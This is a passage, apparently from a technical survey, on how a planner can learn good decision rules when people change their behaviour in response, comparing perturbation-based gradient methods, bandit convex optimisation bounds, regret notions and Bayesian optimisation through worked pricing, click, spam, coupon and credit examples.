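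The argument also requires that honest senders don't change their messages. If they did, their loss would be a decreasing function of a convex score, and such a function need not be convex. Even where Dong and colleagues' conditions hold, they guarantee only that the loss is convex, whereas Munro's theorem needs it to be strongly convex.

### When the data as a whole make the loss convex

Miller and colleagues make assumptions about the data instead of about individual costs. Let G(b, r) = −F(b, r) be the average loss when the planner applies rule b to people who responded to rule r. The planner's actual loss from rule β is then G(β, β).

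Their main condition, mixture dominance, concerns the data that people produce under a rule partway between two others. For any fixed b, the average loss on that data must be no higher than on a mixture of the data from the other two rules, in matching proportions. In other words, G must be convex in r.

This is not enough by itself, even if G is also convex in b. The function −br is a straight line in each variable separately, but setting b = r = β gives −β², which is concave. Miller and colleagues therefore also limit how strongly b and r interact. With one coefficient and smooth functions, the curvature of G(β, β) is the sum of three parts:

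- The curvature in b is at least c, by strong convexity on fixed data.
- Twice the mixed derivative is at least −2εs, where ε is the sensitivity of the data and s the smoothness of the loss.
- The curvature in r is at least zero, by mixture dominance.

The total is at least c − 2εs, so the loss is strongly convex when ε is below c/(2s). In the earlier example, where retraining reached the worst rule, c = s = 1 and ε = 0.75, so the bound is −0.5. The loss in that example, −0.25β², has a curvature of exactly −0.5.

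Mixture dominance holds if the loss is convex in the data and a change in the rule only shifts or stretches the data in proportion to β. The click example fits this description because X = Z + γβ1. But the theorem does not apply, because squared error is not smooth in the required sense. The theorem also allows for the least favourable interaction between b and r. At the best click rule, the interaction in β1 instead adds 2.4 to the curvature in that direction. At β0 = −1 and β1 = 0, the interaction is negative and outweighs the other contributions to the curvature.

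The loss can be convex even when responses to the rule are strong. In Miller and colleagues' election example, predicting a wide margin discourages people from voting, which shifts the actual margin by μ′β for some fixed vector μ. If the prediction is β′x, the error is linear in β, so its square is convex however large μ is.

A planner could test the curvature, but not easily. Comparing producers whose two signs match with those whose signs differ gives an estimate of the mixed derivative. The derivative is 2.4 at the best click rule, but with 1,000 producers and h = 0.1 the estimate's standard error is about 5. To measure the curvature in each coefficient separately, the platform would also need an unperturbed group. Even a precise estimate would describe only one part of the range. Munro acknowledges that a planner cannot verify strong concavity in advance, and that without it the method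 may stop at a local peak or a saddle point.

### Munro's simulations

Munro runs the perturbation method in the same click simulation as the other approaches, with 1,000 producers in each of 1,000 periods. He also simulates an online seller over 500 periods.

| Approach | Clicks: average squared error | Pricing: average revenue relative to the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule, known from the start | 1.1176 | 0 |
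| Perturbation method | 1.1180 | −0.25 |
| Retraining | 1.1261 | −24.45 |
| Naive rule | 1.7448 | −48.21 |

The click result suggests that the method can work with batches of ordinary size, which the theorem does not establish. The gap of 0.0004 from the best rule probably excludes the effect of the experiment itself, because perturbations of 0.1 would alone add about 0.04. The gap is also smaller than the 0.0006 that one period at the naive rule would add to the average. It is well within sampling error, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the method converged.

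In the pricing simulation, a customer's natural browsing measure Z is uniform between 10 and 20, and willingness to pay V is normally distributed around 5 + Z. The seller charges p0 + p1X, where X is the browsing measure it observes, and the customer buys a quantity equal to V minus the price. Customers can lower X at a cost of (X − Z)²/(2γ), with γ uniform between 0 and 3.

The naive rule, which would be best if nobody manipulated, has p0 = 2.5 and p1 = 0.5. Once customers respond to it, those with a high γ reduce X so much that it hardly predicts willingness to pay. Retraining then sets p1 close to zero. Customers now have nothing to gain from changing X, so they go back to browsing naturally, and the next refit returns to the naive rule. Munro finds that retraining keeps switching between these two rules. Its average loss is about half the naive rule's, because the nearly uniform price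 costs the seller very little.

The pricing model also shows why limits on the coefficients matter. A customer has a finite best response only if p1²γ is below 1. If the seller starts from the naive rule with h = 0.1, some customers will face p1 = 0.6. Those with γ above 2.78 will want to reduce X without limit, unless the seller sets a minimum price.

The figures in the table fit a direct calculation from Munro's design in which prices cannot fall below zero. The best rule earns about 100.7 per customer, a uniform price of 10 earns 100, and the naive rule earns about 52. The perturbation method earns 0.25 less than the best rule and only about 0.4 more than the uniform price. Almost all of its advantage over the naive rule comes from avoiding excessive price discrimination, which a seller could also avoid by charging everyone the same price.

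## How does the method relate to online convex optimisation?

Munro's results assume large batches drawn from one unchanging population. A lender may instead see applicants one at a time, and the mix may change from month to month. Online convex optimisation deals with such cases. It includes an algorithm closely related to Munro's, with guarantees that hold however the population changes, although its regret falls more slowly.

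### Choosing before the loss is known

In each round t, the planner chooses a rule βₜ from a convex set and then incurs a loss ℓₜ(βₜ). Each ℓₜ is convex but need not be related to earlier losses, so the planner cannot hope to choose the best rule in every round. Researchers instead study regret, which here is the planner's total loss minus the total loss of the single rule that would have done best over all T rounds. As Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) point out in *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning*, finding that rule would require perfect knowledge of the future, so it serves only as a benchmark.

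If the planner sees the gradient of ℓₜ after each choice, ordinary gradient descent keeps regret within a constant multiple of √T, a result that Flaxman and colleagues credit to Martin Zinkevich. Regret per round falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

In the bandit version, the planner sees only the loss of the rule it used. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because gamblers learn what the machine they played paid but not what the others would have paid. Flaxman and colleagues give the example of a company that divides its advertising among several channels each week and learns only its total profit.

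### Folding the response into the loss

Suppose that one agent arrives in each round and responds to a rule β with characteristics xₜ(β). The planner's loss can then be written as a function of β alone:

ℓₜ(β) = loss(β, xₜ(β))

The planner does not know how the agent would have responded to other rules, so it can calculate this folded loss only for the rule it used, which is all a bandit algorithm needs. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), any standard algorithm for bandit convex optimisation will work if the folded loss is convex. This also requires the agent to react only to the current rule. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) note in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that earlier methods of this kind assume an immediate best response.

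When the population can change arbitrarily, every agent's folded loss has to be convex, not just the average. The spammers in Dong and colleagues' model meet this condition, but the producers in the click example do not. For a post with prediction error e = Y − β0 − β1X, the Hessian of the folded loss e² has determinant −8γe. This is negative, so the loss is not convex, whenever the platform underrates a post whose producer can buy clicks. At the best rule, this is the case for half of all posts.

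If producers are drawn independently from one population, only the average loss needs to be convex, and it is convex near the best rule. But if an adversary could choose which producers arrive, the guarantees below would not cover the click example.

### Gradient descent from one loss per round

The algorithm by Flaxman and colleagues uses the one-point gradient estimate. With K coefficients and perturbation size h, each round has three steps:

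1. The planner draws a direction v uniformly from the unit sphere and applies the rule βₜ + hv.
2. The planner observes the loss ℓₜ(βₜ + hv).
3. The planner computes gₜ = (K/h) ℓₜ(βₜ + hv) v and moves from βₜ to βₜ − ηgₜ, or to the nearest permitted rule if that point lies outside the permitted set.

The set in step 3 is slightly smaller than the full set of rules, so that the next perturbation cannot produce a rule outside the full set.

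On average, gₜ equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is ℓₜ averaged over all rules within a distance h of βₜ. For example, with one coefficient, the average of ℓ between β − h and β + h has slope [ℓ(β + h) − ℓ(β − h)]/(2h), which is also the mean of the two possible one-point estimates. The smoothed loss has a gradient even if ℓₜ has a kink, as hinge loss does.

To bound the regret, suppose that every loss lies between −C and C and changes by at most M per unit change in the coefficients. Suppose also that the best fixed rule β* is at most a distance r from the starting rule. Each step changes the squared distance to β* by at most

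−2ηgₜ′(βₜ − β*) + η²‖gₜ‖²

Because the smoothed loss is convex, the average of gₜ′(βₜ − β*) is at least the regret on that loss in round t. If no gradient estimate is longer than G, summing over the T rounds bounds the total regret on the smoothed loss by r²/(2η) + ηTG²/2. The best step size, η = r/(G√T), reduces this bound to rG√T. The one-point estimate has length at most KC/h, so the bound becomes rKC√T/h.

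The planner's actual loss differs from the smoothed loss at βₜ by at most 2hM, and the two losses differ at β* by at most hM. The actual regret is therefore at most

rKC√T/h + 3hMT

plus a term for the smaller set, which is also proportional to hT and does not affect the rate. A larger h makes the estimates less noisy but moves the planner further from the rules it means to use. The two terms are equal when h = √(rKC/(3M)) · T^(−1/4), and the total is then

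2√(3rKCM) · T^(3/4)

The average regret per round falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

If the losses are smooth, as Munro assumes, smoothing and perturbing change them only by order h². The same calculation then gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3), provided the best rule is not close to the edge of the set. Flaxman and colleagues also suggest subtracting the previous round's loss when losses change slowly. This would reduce the noise for the same reason that the intercept does in Munro's regression.

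A second evaluation in each round would help much more. The losses at βₜ + hv and βₜ − hv differ by at most 2hM, so the length of the two-point estimate is at most KM for any h. The planner can then make h tiny, and regret returns to order √T. *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (2015) gives a simple method that is optimal for losses of this type.

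But the same agent would then have to respond separately to two rules. Wager and Xu consider this implausible for a platform unless it can run simultaneous experiments in two identical cities.

### The best rates from a single evaluation

More complicated algorithms achieve √T regret with only one evaluation per round. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2015 that this rate was possible for one coefficient, and in 2017 they gave an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time for any number of coefficients. Since then, researchers have mainly tried to reduce the regret's dependence on K. *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) reduced it to K^3.5, and Bakhtiari and colleagues reduced it to K^1.5.

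For a rule with ten coefficients, the last column below shows how many rounds it takes for each bound to fall below that of Flaxman and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Work | Regret bound | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues, 2005 | √K · T^(3/4) | |
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2017 | K^9.5 · √T | 10^36 |
| *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, 2024 | K^3.5 · √T | 10^12 |
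| Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026 | K^1.5 · √T | 10^4 |

*The Price of Hidden Curvature* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) shows that little room for improvement remains. Once T exceeds K^(10/3), no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than K^(4/3) · √T. Between K² and K^(10/3) rounds, the limit is √K · T^(3/4), which the simple 2005 algorithm matches up to a constant factor. This range is 100 to about 2,150 rounds for ten coefficients and 10,000 to 4.6 million rounds for a hundred.

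The language models GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the proof under the two researchers' guidance. The proof uses losses whose values give information about the location of their minimum only for rules inside a narrow tube, so the planner first needs many rounds to find the tube.

The algorithm by Bakhtiari and colleagues draws each rule from a normal distribution and uses the one observed loss to estimate both the gradient and the second derivatives. It then adjusts the distribution's spread in each direction to the estimated curvature, whereas Munro's method perturbs every coefficient by the same amount.

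Its guarantee is of little practical use, though. The full bound includes the factor (100 log(100TK/δ))^5, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ten coefficients, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this factor alone exceeds 10^16, although regret cannot exceed 10,000 because each loss lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but Tor Lattimore's textbook *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) warns that the basic version of the method is hard to tune. A planner with a few thousand rounds therefore has little reason to prefer it to simple gradient steps.

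### Why large batches seem to converge faster

In Munro's theorem, regret in round t falls like 1/t, so total regret grows only like log T. This seems to contradict a 2013 result by Ohad Shamir. As Wager and Xu report it, a planner who sees one noisy value of the objective per round cannot make expected regret grow more slowly than √T, even if the planner knows in advance that the objective is a quadratic with a given curvature.

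A round provides one number in Shamir's setting, whereas in Munro's algorithm it provides n results under many different rules, and averaging over them removes most of the noise. In the click example at the stable rule, with h = 0.1, a one-point estimate of the slope in β1 from a single producer is typically off by about 20. The estimate from a batch of 1,000 separately perturbed producers is off by about 0.5.

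By a standard bound, if the loss is strongly convex with curvature σ and the steps shrink like 1/t, total regret is at most about G² log T/(2σ), where G² is now the average squared length of the gradient estimate. With one agent per round, G² is of order 1/h², and the perturbations add regret of order h²T. The best h makes the total of order √(T log T), close to Shamir's limit. With a large number n of agents per round, h can shrink while nh² still grows. G² then approaches the squared length of the true gradient and the regret added by the perturbations disappears, so the total is of order log T.

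Measured per person, the advantage largely disappears. Suppose that N people arrive in batches of n. A planner who uses only their results faces a bandit problem with N rounds in which it happens to update rarely. By Shamir's result, total regret over all N people, including the cost of perturbing their rules, cannot grow more slowly than √N. With the best h, Munro's algorithm has total regret of order

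n log T + √(N log T)

for a smooth, strongly convex loss. The first term dominates only while the number of rounds is not much larger than the batch size. This is the case that Munro's theorem covers. Large batches therefore suit a planner who can update only occasionally, but they do not reduce the number of people it needs to learn from.

Wager and Xu add that separate perturbations bring gains similar to those from a second evaluation of the objective, which is how *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) obtains its faster rates. Both techniques remove the noise that affects everyone in a round.

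### When only some agents are strategic

Dong and colleagues improve on the 2005 algorithm for populations in which some agents do not respond to the rule, such as the honest senders in their spam example. After classifying a message, the planner learns whether it was spam. If it was not, the sender would have written the same message under any rule, so the gradient has no term for the sender's response and the planner can calculate it exactly from the message. If it was spam, the planner uses the one-point estimate. The planner has to perturb the rule every time because it learns only afterwards whether the sender was strategic.

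Let φ be the share of strategic agents. The long, noisy estimates now occur in only a share φ of rounds, which reduces the best perturbation size by a factor of φ^(1/4). Regret is then at most a constant times

√T + φ^(1/4) · √K · T^(3/4)

This reduces to the √T bound for gradient descent if nobody is strategic, and to the bound of Flaxman and colleagues if everybody is. The slower term scales with the fourth root of the strategic share, so even with 1 per cent spammers it is about 32 per cent of its size with spammers only. It grows no faster than √T only if the total number of spammers stays bounded as T grows.

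The planner needs only an upper bound on φ, but it must know which agents were strategic. A content platform could not use this method on fake clicks, because learning a post's quality does not reveal whether its producer bought clicks.

### Two kinds of regret

Regret compares the planner's losses with those of another rule, and there are two ways to calculate the other rule's losses. Ordinary, or external, regret applies that rule to the characteristics agents actually showed, whereas Stackelberg regret applies it to the characteristics they would have shown in response to it. Since the folded loss includes this response, an algorithm with low regret on folded losses also has low Stackelberg regret.

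In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) show that the two can conflict. In their example, a planner chooses between two email filters, here called A and B. Senders know which filter is in use and can alter their emails slightly to get through. The table gives the share of emails that each filter misclassifies.

| | Emails adapted to A | Emails adapted to B |
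|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Filter B | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Filter A is the better choice because it misclassifies 20 per cent of emails when in use, while B misclassifies 25 per cent. But B looks better on the data collected under either filter. Three quarters of the emails are legitimate but narrowly fail A unless their senders change them. The senders do so when A is in use but have no need to when B is, so A would reject all these emails in the data collected under B.

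If the planner uses A in a fraction a of rounds, the average regret per round is 0.15a by the ordinary measure and 0.05(1 − a) by the Stackelberg measure, so no value of a makes both zero. A planner who picks a standard algorithm for ordinary regret will settle on B, the worse filter, because keeping that regret low requires using B almost always. Low Stackelberg regret requires using A almost always.

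Filter B is a stable rule and filter A is the optimal one, so the problem is the same as with retraining. In the click example, the stable rule has no ordinary regret but a Stackelberg regret of about 0.009 per post. The optimal rule has an ordinary regret of about 0.009, because refitting would appear to improve it, and no Stackelberg regret. Stackelberg regret is more useful to a planner choosing a rule, since agents would respond to any alternative the planner adopted.

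### Populations that change

Online guarantees need no assumption about how the agents are generated. Dong and colleagues let an adversary choose every agent's characteristics and costs, provided it does not react to the planner's earlier rules. Bakhtiari and colleagues allow the adversary to react to those rules, but their benchmark holds the resulting sequence of losses fixed, so it does not account for how a different rule might have changed later losses.

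Large batches don't require a fixed population either. Wager and Xu's theorem applies to any sequence of daily conditions, as long as the objective is strongly concave every day. The same steps work for Munro's algorithm, so a platform with large batches can keep the log T rate while its population changes.

Low regret does not guarantee good results, however, because the best fixed rule may do badly. Suppose producers can buy fake clicks only every other month. A platform that switched between the best rule for each kind of month would have an average loss of 1.058. The best fixed rule has a weight of about 0.78 and a loss of 1.135, so a platform with no regret could still lose 0.077 more per post than one that switched.

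Zinkevich also compared gradient descent with a benchmark that changes over time. If the benchmark rule moves a total distance P, regret is of order √(T(1 + P)). This guarantee is useful when the best rule drifts slowly, but not when it jumps back and forth every month. Flaxman and colleagues expected that similar guarantees could hold when the planner sees only losses.

### What the planner sees besides the loss

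A bandit algorithm uses only the planner's losses, but a planner normally sees each person's characteristics and outcome as well. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that the planner can use these data to estimate how any other rule would have done on the same people. If people did not respond to the rule at all, data from a single rule would be enough to find the best one, apart from sampling error, whereas a bandit algorithm would still have to try one rule after another.

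Munro's regression leaves out the same information. At the naive click rule, the direct part of the slope in β1 can be estimated from a batch of 1,000 producers without an experiment, with a standard error of about 0.11. The perturbation estimate of the full slope has a standard error of about 0.77. Combining the two would not help much, because the response part must still be estimated from the perturbations, and that estimate is about as noisy as the one for the full slope.

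To learn more from the data, the planner must know something about how people respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume a limit on how far the data can move when the rule changes. Their regret bound depends on the strength of the response and not on how sharply the loss varies with the rule, and it approaches √T as the response disappears. Chen and colleagues instead assume that nobody can change their characteristics by more than a distance δ. An email written for one filter is therefore at most 2δ from the email the same sender would write for another. If the first email is more than 2δ from the second filter's boundary, the planner knows how the second filter would have classified the sender's other email, without having used that filter.

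## What can be guaranteed when the objective has several peaks?

The guarantees so far require an objective with a single peak, which a planner usually cannot check in advance. If it has several peaks, gradient steps still lead to a rule where the gradient is close to zero, but another rule may be much better. Methods that search the whole range can find that better rule, but the number of trials they need grows very quickly with the number of coefficients.

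A small change gives the coupon example a second peak. Suppose that half of the customers who would buy anyway can leave the product in the cart at a cost spread evenly between $1 and $3, while the other half never do. A coupon is still worth $5, so customers in the first half start to imitate the reluctant ones when the coupon probability q passes 0.2, and all of them do so by 0.6.

| Coupon probability q | Average profit |
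|---|---|
| 0.2 | $5.375 |
| 0.4 | $5.50 |
| 0.6 | $5.375 |
| 0.8 | $5.50 |
| 1 | $5.625 |

A seller who starts at q = 0.2 and follows the gradient stops at 0.4. Only values of q above 0.8 give more profit, and the seller can't learn about them by comparing 0.3 with 0.5. Profit rises again after 0.6 because a higher q then wins more reluctant customers without attracting any more imitators.

The objective can also lose its extra peaks when some people never respond to the rule. Lee and Zrnic show that if a share α of the data is unaffected by the rule, and mixture dominance holds, the planner's loss has curvature of at least c − 2(1 − α)εs. In the example from Miller and colleagues where retraining reached the worst rule, the loss becomes strongly convex once such data makes up more than a third of the total. Mixture dominance fails in the coupon example above, because imitation spreads and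 then stops.

### Convergence to a stationary point

A stationary point is a rule at which the gradient is zero. Hikima and Takeda, in an analysis first released in October 2025 and later revised, prove that gradient steps come close to one under weak assumptions. The loss must have a finite lower limit, but it need not be convex or have an upper limit. They also assume that:

- the variance of a single observed loss is at most σ² under every rule;
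- the gradient changes by at most J per unit of change in the coefficients;
- for their sharper results, the second derivatives also change gradually.

The planner moves from β to β − ηg, where g is the gradient estimate and η is a fixed step size of at most 1/(4J). The second assumption then gives

L(β − ηg) ≤ L(β) − (η/4)‖∇L(β)‖² + (3η/4)‖∇L(β) − g‖²

Each step therefore lowers the loss unless the estimate is poor or the gradient is already short. The total reduction cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up T rounds and rearranging shows that the average squared length of the gradient is at most

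4(starting loss − lowest loss)/(ηT) + 3(average squared error of the estimates)

This argument does not depend on convexity. The bound applies to an average over rounds, so Hikima and Takeda's algorithm returns a rule chosen at random from those it visited.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the click platform starts from the naive rule, knows every gradient exactly and sets η at 0.02. The bound guarantees a typical gradient length of 0.25 only after about 2,000 rounds, but the gradient is already that short after 23. The click example meets the bound's assumptions only if the coefficients stay within limits, as with Munro's theorem.

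A small gradient is informative when there is only one peak. Near the best click rule, a gradient of length 0.1 means the loss is at most about 0.005 above the minimum. With several peaks, a small gradient doesn't limit how much better other rules might be. In the example from Miller and colleagues, even the worst rule is a stationary point. Gradient steps that start slightly to one side of it at least move away, whereas retraining moves back towards it.

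### How many observations it takes

The sample complexity of a method is the number of noisy observations it needs to reach a given accuracy. Here the accuracy, ε, is the largest gradient length the planner will accept. A low sample complexity matters because the planner has to deploy a rule to obtain each observation.

Hikima and Takeda's estimator averages the two-point estimate over N random directions. The table compares its bounds with others for a rule with K coefficients, leaving out constants.

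| Method | Basic assumptions | Smoother objective |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods with one normal direction per step | K⁴ε^(−6) | |
| One coefficient at a time | K³ε^(−6) | K^2.5 ε^(−5) |
| Several directions of random signs | K³ε^(−6) | K^2.5 ε^(−5) |
| Several sphere or normal directions | K²ε^(−6) | K²ε^(−5) |

With ten coefficients, the factor that depends on K falls from 10,000 in the first row to 100 in the last. Part of this improvement comes from a tighter proof rather than a better method. A method by Liu and colleagues for slowly changing data also has a bound of K²ε^(−6), but only for losses with a fixed upper limit, and the bound grows with the sixth power of that limit.

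Under the last bound, K²ε^(−5), doubling the number of coefficients requires four times as many observations, and halving ε requires 32 times as many. The factor is 32 because halving the error of each gradient estimate takes eight times as many observations, as in Munro's setting, and the planner needs four times as many rounds. Without the extra smoothness, each estimate takes 16 times as many observations, so the total is 64 times as many. By comparison, Hikima and Takeda list methods for problems with convex structure that need K²ε^(−4) observations to get within a distance ε of the best rule, so halving that distance takes 16 times as many.

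The totals can be very large. For K = 10 and ε = 0.1, K²ε^(−5) is ten million, before constants. These are worst-case guarantees, and Hikima and Takeda leave open whether any method could improve on them.

### Why random directions have the better bound

Suppose two planners use the same number of observations and move the coefficients by the same total distance h each time. One changes one coefficient at a time, by the full h. The other moves in random directions, changing each of the K coefficients by only about h/√K. Their gradient estimates have sampling errors of similar size, but the second planner's smaller changes to each coefficient cause less bias, and the bound on the squared bias is K times lower. The second planner can therefore use a larger h, which reduces the sampling error.

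Random directions also add their own error, because moving in one direction gives no information about slopes at right angles to it. This error shrinks as the planner averages over more directions. Hikima and Takeda find that trying a new direction helps more than taking another observation in an old one, since it reduces both this error and the sampling noise. Their best bounds use a single observation of each rule, which is practical only if the planner can show each person a different rule.

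Random signs also spread each move over all the coefficients, so their weaker bound may be due more to the proof than to the method. The ranking also depends on the type of noise. Berahas and colleagues concluded in 2022 that changing one coefficient at a time was more accurate, but they allowed for measurement errors that do not average out, however many directions are used.

### Tests on prices and credit data

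Hikima and Takeda first tested the methods on prices for 30 products, using a simulation partly based on Japanese supermarket data. Each method had 5,000 observations. Random directions earned more than changing one price at a time in five of the six simulated weeks. The gap was usually small, but in one week in May random directions averaged about 50, compared with 46 for changing one price at a time. The simple one-point method reached only 29 that week.

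The second test is a loan decision based on real credit data. The rule uses 11 characteristics to predict whether an applicant will default, so it has 12 coefficients including the intercept. Simulated applicants see the coefficients with a normally distributed error. They gain 2 from a favourable decision and lose the squared distance by which they change their characteristics. Every method started with all coefficients at 1 and again had 5,000 observations. The table shows averages over 100 trials on data the methods had not used. AUC is the chance that the rule ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

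| Method | Loss | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient at a time | 0.785 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Sphere directions | 0.779 | 0.602 | 0.646 |
| Normal directions | 0.800 | 0.603 | 0.644 |
| One-point | 0.887 | 0.588 | 0.631 |
| One-point with variance reduction | 0.865 | 0.593 | 0.635 |

The two-point methods clearly beat the one-point methods, but the results among the two-point methods go against the theory. Sphere directions have the lowest loss, though it is only 0.006 lower than the loss from changing one coefficient at a time, or about half a standard error. Changing one coefficient at a time is more accurate by 0.013, which is nearly three standard errors. Hikima and Takeda suggest that constants, tuning and the limited number of observations matter more here than the worst-case rates.

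All five methods were also still far from finished. A rule with every coefficient at zero gives each applicant a default probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, however people respond. Every method had a higher average loss than that. The experiment therefore compares their early progress from a poor starting rule, and is weak evidence about which would eventually find the best stationary point.

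### Fewer rounds but as many observations

Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag (2026), in *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing*, instead change the distribution of the perturbations by combining normal perturbations with random shifts from an exponential distribution. For an objective that may have kinks but has limited slopes, the average squared length of the usual gradient estimate can grow with K². With the new perturbations it grows only with K, even when the data respond to the rule in an unknown way.

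For convex objectives, this reduces the number of rounds from order K²ε^(−2) to Kε^(−2), where ε is now the permitted gap in the objective. The number of observations remains of order K²ε^(−2), because each round needs more of them. With ten coefficients, the planner would make about a tenth as many updates but use about ten times as many people for each. This helps if the planner needs to limit the number of updates, but not if people are scarce. Wang and colleagues report a similar improvement for non-convex objectives, where the guarantee is again an approximate stationary point.

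### Why the best rule may leave treatment to chance

Munro first proposed gradient steps, but later replaced them with a search over the whole range of rules. In the later versions, the rule gives each observable group a probability of treatment. Without strategic behaviour, the best rule is a cutoff that treats everyone in a group that benefits on average and nobody in the others. With strategic behaviour, the planner may have to consider every probability between 0 and 1. In the original coupon example, the best probability was 0.75.

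Munro extends that example to a continuous measure of browsing behaviour. The natural value is centred on 1 for reluctant customers and on −1 for customers who would buy anyway. The seller chooses a logit curve, an S-shaped function giving the probability of a coupon at each measured value. Customers who would buy anyway can raise their measured value, at a cost proportional to the square of the change.

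| Rule and behaviour | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Best rule if nobody manipulates | $5.72 |
| Same rule after customers respond | $5.49 |
| Best logit rule given the response | $5.55 |

The first rule is close to a step, so a customer just below the step can gain a coupon by changing very little. Many do, and the group just above the step comes to include many people who would have paid full price. The best logit rule rises more gradually, so a small change in behaviour only slightly increases the chance of a coupon. Some reluctant customers then get no coupon, but the seller avoids enough wasted coupons to recover about a quarter of the $0.23 that manipulation cost.

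Randomisation is useful here because the people who respond are those the planner would rather not treat. In Munro's second example, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a certification course. The upgrade raises profit by $5 on advanced customers and lowers it by $4 on basic ones, and only advanced customers would take the course to get it. Offering the upgrade to everyone who completes the course raises the completion rate among advanced customers from 50 to 75 per cent. Average profit is $6.875, compared with $6.25 if behaviour had stayed the same. The firm has no reason to discourage this response, so the cutoff rule is best. It is therefore very useful for a planner to know whether treating the people who would change their behaviour helps or harms its objective.

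### Searching the whole range

Munro gives two reasons for no longer using gradient steps. A planner cannot easily verify that the objective is concave. Each change of rule also takes engineering work and requires customers to adjust, so the planner wants to try as few rules as possible. The March 2022 version and Munro's 2025 article in *Management Science* instead use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using the results of all earlier ones.

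Everyone who arrives in the same period now faces the same rule, which gives people time to learn about it from each other. The planner gives up the advantages of perturbing the rule separately for each person, but could still test several rules at once on separate clusters of people, as Munro suggests.

The method starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible objective functions. Under this distribution, the results of any set of rules are jointly normal, and rules that are close together have similar results. Munro uses the squared exponential kernel, which sets the covariance between the results of β and β′ at

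k(β, β′) = v exp(−‖β − β′‖²/(2l²))

where v is the prior variance and l determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Let D be the list of rules tried so far, y their average results, m the prior mean and σ² now the variance of the noise in each average. The updated mean and variance at any rule β are

- mean: m(β) + k(β, D)[k(D, D) + σ²I]⁻¹[y − m(D)]
- variance: k(β, β) − k(β, D)[k(D, D) + σ²I]⁻¹k(D, β)

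Munro's printed formulas leave out the matrix inverse. Without it, noisier results would have more influence on the estimate instead of less.

In each period, the upper-confidence algorithm tries the rule with the highest value of

mean + √α × standard deviation

where α controls how much the planner explores. A rule can score well because it looks good or because the planner knows little about it.

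Suppose the seller in the two-peak example has a prior mean of $5.30, a prior standard deviation of $0.30 and l = 0.2, and sets √α at 2. The seller tries q = 0.4 on 10,000 customers and observes an average profit of $5.50, with a standard error of about $0.04. The score at 0.4 is then about 5.58. The score at q = 1 is still about 5.90, because 0.4 is too far away for the result there to be informative. The seller therefore tries other values, whereas a seller who followed the gradient would stay at 0.4.

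### What the search can promise

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, bound the algorithm's total regret using the information gain γ, which is the most that T noisy results could reveal about the objective. If the function is smooth, each result also reveals a lot about nearby rules, so later trials add less and less and γ grows slowly. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound that Munro uses is of order

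√(T(log T)^(K+1))

Regret per period therefore goes to zero without any assumption of concavity. Srinivas and colleagues describe the dependence on dimension as surprisingly weak in some important cases, and here K appears only in the power of a logarithm. That power still matters at realistic values of T. If regret in each period is at most 1, total regret cannot exceed T, so a bound above T is useless. Ignoring constants, this bound stays below T only after about 93 periods with two coefficients, 24 million with five and 5 × 10^17 with ten.

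The bound also assumes that the objective is a random draw from the prior. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* explains that for a fixed function, the original analysis gives the weaker rate γ√T instead of √(γT), although a 2013 algorithm removes the difference.

The same 2020 paper reports similar bounds for Thompson sampling, in which the planner draws one possible function at random from the updated distribution and tries the rule that is best under that function.

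Munro tests the algorithm in a simulation built on a survey experiment, with 2,000 people in each of 500 periods and two treatment probabilities to choose. Averaged over 50 repetitions, regret per period falls quickly towards zero. But with the parameters he reports, the objective is concave in the two probabilities, so gradient steps would also have been suitable, and the simulation does not test the case for which Munro chose the method. When the second group is not treated, for example, the objective is about 0.348q − 0.271q², where q is the first group's probability of treatment. This has a single peak at 0.644, the value Munro gives for the best rule.

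### Using knowledge of the loss

The method of Jagadeesan and colleagues also searches the whole range, but it can discard some rules without trying them. It relies on knowledge of the loss and a limit on how strongly people respond.

In the two-peak example, suppose the seller knows that changing q by 0.1 alters the behaviour of at most 12.5 per cent of the customers who would buy anyway. After a trial at 0.4, it can calculate that q = 0.2 would earn $5.25 if everyone behaved as before. Lowering q to 0.2 could stop at most a quarter of the customers who would buy anyway from imitating, which would add no more than $0.125. Profit at 0.2 is therefore at most $5.375, less than the $5.50 at 0.4. Ignoring sampling error, the same calculation rules out every other value below 0.4. It does not rule out values above 0.4, so the seller would keep searching there.

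This saves many trials when responses are weak, but Hikima and Takeda point out that the number of observations such searches need still grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Trying ten values of each coefficient in every combination takes 100 trials for two coefficients and ten billion for ten.

A planner with many coefficients can instead take gradient steps from several starting rules and compare the final rules. In the coupon example, starting at 0.2 leads to 0.4 and starting at 0.9 leads to 1. The seller would need about 7,400 customers under each of the two final rules for the $0.125 difference in profit to reach two standard errors. With more coefficients, there may be peaks that none of the starting rules leads to.

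## What changes when agents compete with one another?

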